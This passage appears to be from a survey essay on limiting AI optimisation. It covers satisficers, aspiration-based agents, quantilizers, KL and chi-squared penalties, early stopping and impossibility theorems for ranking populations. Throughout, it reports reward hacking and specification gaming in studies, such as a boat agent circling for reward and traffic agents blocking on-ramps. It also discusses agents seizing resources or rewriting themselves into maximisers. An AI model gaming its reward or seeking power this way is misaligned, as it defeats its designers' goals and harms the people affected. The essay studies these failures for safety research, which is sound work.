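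The agent must also be able to carry out the extreme plan. In *Attainable optimum*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the highest point of a function from the best option an agent can find and obtain. If an attempt to seize resources has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the agent without its clips, the checking plan succeeds at most 99% of the time, and the agent prefers the simple plan. Greater ability could make a takeover more likely to succeed, but it could also make an ordinary count more reliable, which would leave less to gain from a takeover. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger, so a satiable goal may restrain some capable agents, but its designers can't count on that.

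### Charging for resources and side effects

A small penalty on resource use can reverse the choice. Suppose the simple plan uses 1 unit of resources, the checking plan uses 1,000, and the function subtracts c for each unit. The simple plan then scores higher whenever c is above about one in a million. If c exceeds 0.999, the agent scores highest by making nothing. Any value between these limits favours the simple plan, so the designer has a lot of room for error.

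With more than two plans to choose from, the size of the cost matters more. Suppose a plan that uses r units fails with probability 0.001/r. The agent then maximises 1 − 0.001/r − cr, and the best r is the square root of 0.001/c:

| Cost per unit, c | Resources the agent uses | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches zero |
| One in a billion | 1,000 units | One in a million |
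| One in 10 million | 100 units | One in 100,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 10 units | One in 10,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 1 unit | One in 1,000 |

A cost of one in a million was enough to rule out the checking plan when the only alternative was the simple one, but at that cost the agent now uses about 32 units. The cost still stops the agent from expanding without limit, and setting it ten times too low only roughly triples the agent's resource use.

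An error in what the cost measures is more serious. If the function counts only resources the agent owns, the agent can persuade other companies to do the checking. The measured cost may then be no higher than for the simple plan, in which case no value of c will make the agent prefer the simple plan. Theft might also use fewer resources than honest work. The cost term is another proxy, and the agent optimises it as hard as the number of clips.

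Impact penalties are meant to cover side effects without designers having to list them. They penalise the agent for moving the world away from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes two versions, reachability analysis and attainable utility preservation, that measure which possibilities an agent's actions close off. The paper objects that both measure this from the agent's perspective rather than by what people can still do. For example, an agent that changes every lock in a building and keeps the keys may lose few options, while the residents lose many.

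*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks attainable utility preservation above the agent's task, so that no gain in the task can justify more impact than necessary. The designers then don't need to decide how to weigh task performance against side effects. They still need a sound measure of impact, because a strict minimiser will prefer a bizarre plan if it lowers measured impact even slightly. The proposal also requires a separate safeguard against irreversible actions that a person hasn't explicitly approved.

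### Accepting any plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims for an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that this is more than a way to approximate optimising with less effort. The target is a range of outcomes, and an agent behaves differently once it reaches that range. Someone who stops searching because more searching isn't worth the effort is still optimising, with the effort of searching taken into account.

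If the owner's agent accepts any plan with an average utility of at least 0.95, both the simple plan and the checking plan are good enough. Arbital therefore concludes that a rule like this permits mild behaviour but doesn't exclude extreme behaviour. The agent's choice between the plans depends on something other than the threshold, such as which plan its search finds first.

A satisficer whose threshold is too high behaves like a maximiser. At 0.9999, for example, only the checking plan qualifies. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds a related problem in a simple learning rule, which values each action by its share of past trials times its average reward minus the target. Suppose an agent has used action A in 80% of its trials, with an average reward of 0.7, and action B in 20%, with an average of 0.5. With a target of 0.6, A is worth 0.08 and B is worth −0.02, so the agent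 stays with A. With a target of 0.9, A is worth −0.16 and B is worth −0.08, so the agent switches to B. If the target is out of reach, the agent never settles on one action.

An agent can respond to an unreachable target by refusing the task or by lowering its standard. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) adapts a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which people adjust their aspirations as they learn what is possible. In the paper's version, a software agent refuses when no option meets its minimum levels. The paper draws on a 2009 analysis by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 agents programmed by computer science students. These agents often changed their thresholds during a search, as Selten's theory would predict if the original goal no longer looked realistic. Selten left open where the first aspirations come from. Designers can set them directly, but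 if they must do so before knowing the agent's options, they may easily set them too high.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to the expected number of clips or to the number in each outcome. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected number of at least 9 clips. The agent would accept a plan with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 clips, because the expected number is 10, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. If the designer instead caps the count at 9 in each outcome and has the agent maximise the average capped count, the agent rejects this gamble. But it is then a maximiser with a satiable utility function, and it has a reason to keep checking that it has made 9 clips.

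### Does a limited agent stay limited?

Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can improve itself can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser gets at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same utility function and abilities, because it never passes over a better decision. If working out a complicated plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the satisficer can rewrite itself and leave the planning to the maximiser. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have very good criteria that forbid every version of this move.

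The argument doesn't fully support the title. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to become a maximiser, since it would be satisfied whether or not it changed. One commenter found a case where a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 clips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her target.

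Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, including a commitment to refuse the 9 clips. She would then act as a maximiser would in this game, but in a game where several strategies met her target, she could still choose between them by some other rule.

An agent can also leave itself unchanged and build a new machine. Another commenter thinks the main danger is that a satisficer will meet its goal by building a helper that gathers resources without limit and continues after the goal is met. A rule against building maximisers might not prevent this, because a machine that just copies itself and makes paperclips doesn't maximise anything but could still be very dangerous.

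A limit on how an agent chooses doesn't automatically limit what it creates. A maximiser usually has a reason to preserve its goal, because a successor with a different goal would tend to do worse by the maximiser's current goal. A satisficer has no such reason to preserve its restraint, because any successor that meets the threshold is acceptable. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold for ever doesn't solve this. Armstrong points out that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because no new information could then lower its estimate.

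A satisficer is more likely to build a maximiser when its task is difficult, and difficult tasks are the ones people would most want a very capable agent to do. Making 100 paperclips is easier than building a powerful AI, so a search that stops at the first adequate plan will probably find a harmless plan. If the task is to cure cancer, building a stronger optimiser might well be easier than finding the cure directly.

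### Aiming for a result inside a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, does not assume that more is better. Its agents are given an "aspiration", a range within which some measured quantity should fall. For example, a climate-managing AI might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global economic output. A satisficer asked for at least 21 apples can meet its goal by buying every apple in the city, but an agent that aims for an expected 21 cannot.

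Meeting a target on average doesn't make an agent safe, however. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial climate. It could meet its temperature target in expectation by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm tries to avoid such extremes by adjusting the target at each step:

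1. For each situation and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the current target or, if that is out of the action's reach, the nearest total within reach.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
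5. After seeing the result, move the target to the same relative position within the new range of achievable totals.

In the post's example, an agent wants to get 2.5 apples in expectation. It can stay at home, walk to a market, or take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target for this action |
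|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks walking and staying at home in step 3, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 2.5 apples. If it picks the bus, it takes the bus for certain. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the agent aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market with probability 2/3, the average is again 2.5.

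The post proves that this always works if the agent predicts the probabilities of events correctly and the original target is achievable. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, and it also assumes a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. The probabilities in step 4 preserve the expected total, and so does the rescaling in step 5, because it is linear. The guarantee covers only the average, so an agent that aims for 21 apples could bring home none on half of its trips and 42 on the other half.

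*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For d quantities, the agent first finds d + 1 reference strategies whose expected results surround an acceptable point. With two quantities, these results are the corners of a triangle around the point. The agent then moves and shrinks the set of acceptable results at each step so that the set stays within reach. Dima and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about the environment, the expected result falls inside the original set.

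Many strategies can meet an aspiration, so the agent can pick a safer one. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, and that it stay close to a default way of behaving. They advise against minimising any such criterion completely, since it could be flawed too. Instead, they make the agent less likely to take actions that do badly on the criteria.

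A toy example shows how such criteria can fail. An agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One simple criterion against extreme actions led it to harvest 6, 6 and 2 apples and then rest. Another led it to do nothing for four days and then harvest 2, 6 and 6. Both schedules include days of maximum effort, which the criteria were supposed to prevent. The project therefore turned to criteria that take later steps into account.

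Tests of these agents have been small. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an early attempt to train them by trial and error, reports promising results in problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between a few slot machines, but weaker results in other problems. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the computation needed to find reference strategies grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. They haven't proved this, but their simulations in random environments with two actions per step suggest it is true. The simulations didn't test whether agents using the method behave safely.

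Like any proxy, the range can leave out something that matters. Unlike a maximiser, the agent has no reason to keep taking resources from the omitted good once it has met its aspiration, but it may have no reason to protect that good either. It is also an open question whether the limits persist. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* proposes building the decision algorithm into the agent permanently, so that training can't replace it with a maximiser. It treats a rule against causing other agents to maximise as beyond the project's scope.

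### From aspirations to human power

In the more recent *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham instead propose measuring roughly how many goals people could achieve, given what they know and how others behave. They develop this measure into an objective for an AI. The AI doesn't need to know which goals people actually have, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they had them.

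The AI estimates each person's chance of achieving each possible goal, with a discount for delay. It raises each chance to a power above 1, adds up the results and takes the base-two logarithm to get the person's power in bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest squaring the chances, which favours reliable options. Someone who can achieve two goals for certain then has 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. The formula for a whole population favours equality. With its inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits each count for 2 bits together, while one person with 1 bit and another with 5 count for 0.9.

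The AI maximises this measure "softly", keeping some randomness in its choices, much as the Boltzmann optimiser does. Heitzig and Potham work through simplified situations and argue that such an AI would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave larger-scale estimates and empirical tests to a companion paper.

This approach again relies on a function whose strong optimisation might go wrong. The SatisfIA project began from the hypothesis that nobody should let a powerful AI maximise any function of the state of the world, and human power is such a function. Maximising it softly makes the optimisation weaker, but the AI still optimises it. The measure of power also treats all goals on the list alike, so an AI might increase it by giving people many trivial options instead of a few that matter to them. Designers would no longer have to specify what people want,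 but they would have to decide which possible goals belong on the list.

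## Staying close to trusted behaviour: quantilizers, penalties and early stopping

People often know from experience that a way of acting is safe but cannot say why. Bank traders place thousands of ordinary orders without crashing the market, though nobody has listed everything they avoid. A designer can start from such behaviour, give the agent a proxy û, and limit how far the agent may depart from that behaviour to raise û. This gives some protection to features missing from û, because people already take account of many of them in their ordinary behaviour.

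### How a quantilizer works

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It needs a base distribution, a spread of actions that people regard as safe, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent then follows three steps:

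1. Rank the actions by their expected û.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

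Step 3 divides the probability of each kept action by q, and every other action gets zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for the harm it does. Then

average harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (average harm under the base distribution)/q.

Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance of a disaster is then at most 100 times higher, or one in ten thousand. It is that high only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. If a disastrous action had the highest score, a maximiser would be certain to choose it.

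Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for each action separately. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the heap.

The inequality requires that harm is never negative. Suppose 1% of base actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other 99% do 1 unit of hidden good. The average harm is 0.01, because the good almost cancels the harm. If the harmful actions have the highest û, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those, and its average harm is 100. The inequality would have given a limit of 1, which is the base average of 0.01 divided by q.

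Among strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a quantilizer gets the highest average û, because it makes the best-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and never takes the rest. A strategy that exceeds this ratio for even one action has a weaker guarantee, since that action might cause all the hidden harm.

### Where the guarantee runs out

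The bound is relative to the agent's base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. If all outcomes are equally likely at the start, a choice that keeps many outcomes open will usually leave more of the top-scoring ones available, whatever the goal. A base distribution of human actions avoids this only if people rarely seize power in the situations the agent faces.

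Quantilizing each step separately can also weaken the guarantee over long tasks. Suppose harm follows only if an agent makes one particular choice at each of ten steps, and each choice has a base probability of one in ten. The whole sequence then has a base probability of one in ten billion. But an agent that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.1 might make all ten choices with certainty. Each step stays within the bound, which allows a tenfold increase in probability, but over ten steps these increases multiply to a factor of ten billion. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

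The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-step plans. This keeps the chance of the harmful sequence at or below one in a billion, but it makes the agent much less effective. If each step's score is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, sampling from the best tenth at every step gives an average total of 17.5, while sampling from the best tenth of whole plans gives about 5.5.

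Many mild actions can also do harm together. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance of selling a certain share in a given minute under the base distribution, so about ten normally sell. If selling has the highest û, 1,000 quantilizers with q at 0.01 will all sell at once, and the price may collapse. Each agent is only 100 times as likely to sell as it would be under the base distribution. But the harm from one sale depends on how many others are selling, and under the base distribution all 1,000 would almost never sell in the same minute.

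The bound is least useful for tasks that people almost never achieve. If a fraction p of base actions succeed, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, so an even chance of success requires a q of 2p or less. If a fraction d of base actions are disastrous, the bound on the risk of disaster is then at least d/(2p). To keep that bound at 1%, disasters must be at least 50 times rarer than successes. If one human plan in a trillion would cure cancer and one in a million would be disastrous, a quantilizer with an even chance of finding the cure would have no useful guarantee.

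Taylor also suggests a "targeted-impact" version, which must keep its impact low only within a chosen domain. This could let the agent do more useful work, but the designers must know which domain to protect. As with satisficers, the limit might not last if the agent rewrote itself or built a successor.

### Which unknown values favour it

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation or maximisation. True utility u is the sum of û and a hidden part that the designers left out. Carey assumes that people demonstrate whatever they forget to specify, so the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrated actions. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part of a single action can be:

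| Possible hidden value of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harm without limit, but limited benefit | Quantilize |
| Limited harm, but benefit without limit | Maximise û or imitate |
| Harm and benefit both without limit | Imitate |

If harm can't exceed c, a maximiser's true utility is at least the highest û minus c. Imitation gives at least the average û of the demonstrations minus k, and either guarantee may be better. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, hidden benefits in some demonstrated actions can conceal enormous harm in others, as in the earlier example. Any departure from the demonstrations might then make the harmful actions more likely. This case seems closest to that of an agent with broad responsibilities, whose actions could do great unrecorded good or harm.

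A quantilizer suits a narrower task, where û covers most of the possible benefits and people's ordinary conduct avoids most of the harms. If the hidden part is never positive, average true utility is at least the average û minus k/q. Suppose û is normally distributed over the base actions with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01:

| q | Average û | Largest average hidden harm, k/q | Guaranteed true utility |
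|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.025. Below that, lowering q adds more possible harm than it gains in û. If k is 1 instead, the best q is about 0.8, and the guarantee is −0.90, compared with −1.00 for imitation. The right q therefore depends on how much hidden harm people already do, which designers can only estimate.

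Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations in each. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so an agent trained on the proxy leaned over and fell. In another, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game whose designers wanted the agent to score highly without using a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

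Quantilizers had higher true scores than the trained optimisers in all three environments. But they did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey's theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, where the hidden part can't be positive. The agents learned from a limited sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

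### Corrupted rewards

Quantilizing can also help when an agent receives a false reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, describes a boat-racing agent that goes round in circles because that earns more reward than finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states give false rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are fairly common. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can miss nearly all the true reward available. An agent that tries to maximise the true reward can do just as badly, because it may have no way to tell which states are corrupt.

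Suppose there are 10,000 risky states. At most 100 are corrupt, meaning that they give false rewards, and at least 1,000 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. A maximiser may settle permanently in a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward near 0. If an agent instead picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, then in the worst case it chooses among 1,000 good states and 100 corrupt ones, and its average true reward is about 0.82.

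This works because few states are corrupt and many are good. It would fail if only ten states were truly good. Everitt and colleagues also consider letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most 100 states are corrupt and each state's reward can be observed from more than 200 states, most of those observations must be correct. The agent can then find the true rewards and does not need to choose at random.

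### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling is a practical method similar to the quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore raises average harm at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q at 0.01. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the quantilizer's 2.67.

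A developer can also build a quantilizer from samples by drawing 10,000 answers and picking one at random from the top 100. This has exactly the same limit on harm as choosing the best of 100 answers, but takes 100 times as much computation.

Neither method guarantees an improvement. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the average gold score fell once n was large enough, although the limit on harm still held. A limit that allows harm to increase a hundredfold gives little protection if one answer in 50 is already bad, because every answer could then be bad without exceeding the limit.

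Carey suggests modelling language models as quantilizers, because they generate human-like text. Here, q is the probability that a person would write the prompt, so the guarantee is very weak for unusual prompts. If a prompt appears in one human text in a billion, a harmful continuation can be up to a billion times as common after it as in human text generally.

### Penalties for leaving trusted behaviour

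The KL penalties that developers use to train language models are another way to keep an agent close to its starting behaviour. If the penalty has weight λ, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(û/λ), as a Boltzmann optimiser does. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 uses such a penalty, and Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail if û has a heavy tail.

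A KL penalty limits the average departure from the base distribution, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become. An agent can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 10%, leaving the relative chances of everything else unchanged, with a KL divergence of only about 1.5 bits. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.35, so it could raise the chance of the disaster only to about three in a million.

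In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty, based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the ratio of each event's new probability to its old one, averaged using the new probabilities, minus one. In the disaster example, the divergence is about 10,000, compared with 1.9 for the quantilizer, so a χ² penalty discourages rare extremes far more strongly.

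Their penalty applies to the states an agent visits as well as its choices in each state. This matters because small changes in an agent's choices can lead to very different states. For example, an agent that controls a diabetic patient's insulin can give doses only slightly lower than usual and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for an agent that holds a long conversation or uses tools.

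#### What counts as a proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy û as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward, here u, is positive over the states and actions of a "base policy", such as typical human driving. û and u may differ by any amount for states and actions that never occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent that optimises û gets less true reward than the base policy. Optimising −u is not reward hacking, because −u correlates negatively with u and so isn't a proxy for it. An agent that improves on the base policy but falls short of the optimum isn't reward hacking either.

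They then prove a lower bound on the true gain. With gains in each reward measured in its standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in u ≥ (1/r) × [gain in û − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The reason is that û can be split into a part that follows u and a remainder uncorrelated with u. Shifting the agent's behaviour by a given χ² divergence can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. If this maximum is subtracted from the gain in û, any gain left over must come from u.

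For example, let r be 0.8 and the gain in û 1.8. If the χ² divergence is 4, the square-root term reduces the gain by 1.2, and the guaranteed gain in u is 0.75. If the divergence is 16, the term reduces the gain by 2.4 and the bound is −0.75, so u may have fallen. The theorem also requires that the agent never does anything the base policy would never do.

A quantilizer's χ² divergence from its base distribution is 1/q − 1 if the cut-off is exact. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations at q = 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee any gain at q = 0.1. The quantilizer may still improve u at q = 0.1, but the correlation alone doesn't prove that it will.

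#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, the insulin task, a language model and a small gardening game. In the traffic simulator, the true aim is to reduce total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, which lets motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of decisions, and the insulin proxy prioritises saving money. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the gardening game, a robot that should water tomatoes can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

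The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
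| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time. The χ² penalty on states and actions beat the usual KL penalty in all five environments, though only by a small margin for the language model. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on states alone did even better, scoring −10.24. Most of the benefit in the insulin task seems to come from penalising states as well as actions, since a KL penalty on both scored −48.9.

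The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which designers can't normally measure. In theory, the weight should be the standard deviation of û times √(1 − r²), but it is hard to know r without measuring u. In the experiments, however, χ² penalties on states performed well over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions did, so a developer would have more room for error. The method also relies on a second neural network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the base policy, and its estimates may be wrong.

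### Stopping before the proxy fails

Designers can also keep an agent fairly close to its starting behaviour by stopping the optimisation early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop. It represents each strategy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible strategies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which its total reward rises fastest.

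Training on û moves the agent roughly in û's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from u's, u also rises at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and slide along the face to raise û further, and the turn may take it away from u. Suppose û points east and u points 60° north of east:

| Direction of movement | Change in û per unit of distance | Change in u per unit of distance |
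|---|---|---|
| East, through the interior | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20° south of east, along a face | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 50° south of east, along a face | 0.64 | −0.34 |
| 50° north of east, along a face | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The designers know that the angle between û and u is at most θ, but not which side of û u lies on. If the agent turns φ degrees away from û, its path may be up to θ + φ degrees from u. As long as this total is below 90°, u must still be rising. The designers can measure û, so they should stop the agent when û's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87, so the agent may continue along the face at 20° but must stop at either face at 50°.

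The last row shows a drawback of the rule. Along that face, u would have risen faster than before, but the designers can't tell this case apart from the one in the row above, so they have to give up the gain to avoid the possible loss.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with many randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of experiments, the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only make the final true reward lower.

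The loss tended to be lower when the angle was small. But if the designers assume too small an angle, the rule may allow as much harm as unlimited optimisation. They might estimate the angle from the amount of training data, or by having experts judge a sample of the agent's behaviour. The tests used worlds small enough to compute how often an agent visits each state. In large worlds, that calculation may take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

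Neth proposes a rule that doesn't require knowing the angle. People construct the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop when they notice things getting worse. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how large it is.

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, stopping on time would keep the rise in u from 6.00 to 6.58. If people notice the fall only when the agent reaches (4, 2), the whole gain is gone. Stopping also doesn't restore lost beauty. Because the effects of optimisation may take time to appear, and u may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, people may also stop the agent when it is doing good. Neth considers the stopping rule plausible for public policy, where governments can often change course, although laws and institutions may keep a failing policy going. For AI, the rule also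 requires an agent that lets people switch it off.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops an agent before u could fall, while Neth's stops it after u has begun to fall. If the agent might do something irreversible, only the first kind of rule offers protection, and it depends on a reliable limit on the angle.

### What the limits cost

How much developers lose by limiting optimisation depends on what they would do without the limit. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained without one did worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. No developer can train directly on u, so even the pandemic result is better than the available alternatives.

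Developers have a commercial reason to accept such a limit when the failure is visible. A language model that optimises its reward model too hard eventually produces nonsense, which customers won't pay for, so KL penalties are already common. The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues also suggests that the limit sacrifices little once preference data becomes the constraint, because a larger KL budget would then add almost nothing. While data is plentiful, halving the budget would give up about 29% of the gain in gold score.

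*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers provide few bits of optimisation for the resources they use, and so are probably uncompetitive with larger models trained for longer. A quantilizer supplies log₂(1/q) bits, so each extra bit doubles the limit on harm. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 3.3 bits and raises average û by 0.70, but multiplies the limit on harm by ten.

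The gain from a smaller q appears in every task, while the harm may be rare and may fall on other people. Suppose lowering q adds 0.70 to the value of each task for the developer and raises the chance of a disaster from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. If society loses 100,000 in a disaster, in the same units, but the developer loses at most 500, the developer gains an average of at least 0.25 per task, while society as a whole loses an average of more than 89. *Embedded Agency* describes the same temptation as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A developer facing rivals would have a reason to keep lowering q unless regulation or liability made the developer bear more of the loss.

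A developer can also keep the limit but use a more capable base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that sampling from the actions of very capable agents is riskier, and that some of those agents may be deceptive. The factor 1/q stays the same, but it may multiply a higher probability of bad behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), one model exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases. If that model supplied the base distribution for the same tasks, the limit would allow a quantilizer with any q below 0.139 to exploit a loophole every time.

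## Whether values, or capable agents, need a utility function at all

Satisficers, quantilizers and KL penalties limit how hard an agent pursues a utility function. The problem they address depends on two further assumptions: that a person's present values rank all outcomes, so that there is a true utility u for the proxy to approximate, and that a capable agent has to maximise something.

### Convictions that no ranking can satisfy

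Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of strong moral convictions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that this is a practical problem for any AI that makes high-stakes decisions about lives, such as a system that allocates doctors' time. The simplest theorem he presents comes from unpublished work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It measures each person's welfare by a number that is positive if their life is worth living, and it uses four conditions, all with other things equal:

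- **Quality:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- **Dominance Addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any three welfare levels and any population at the highest. If enough people live at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the middle level.
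- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose the population that Quality requires is 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each, a million people are enough for Inequality Aversion, and a welfare of 3 still counts as very low.

| Population | Size and welfare | What the conditions require |
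|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 | At least as good as Z (Quality) |
| X | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | At least as good as W (Dominance Addition) |
| Y | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as X (Inequality Aversion) |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than Y (Egalitarian Dominance) |

A utility function that met all four conditions would need u(Z) > u(Y) ≥ u(X) ≥ u(W) ≥ u(Z), so Z would have to score higher than itself. If someone thinks a million people are too few for Inequality Aversion, a larger number produces the same contradiction.

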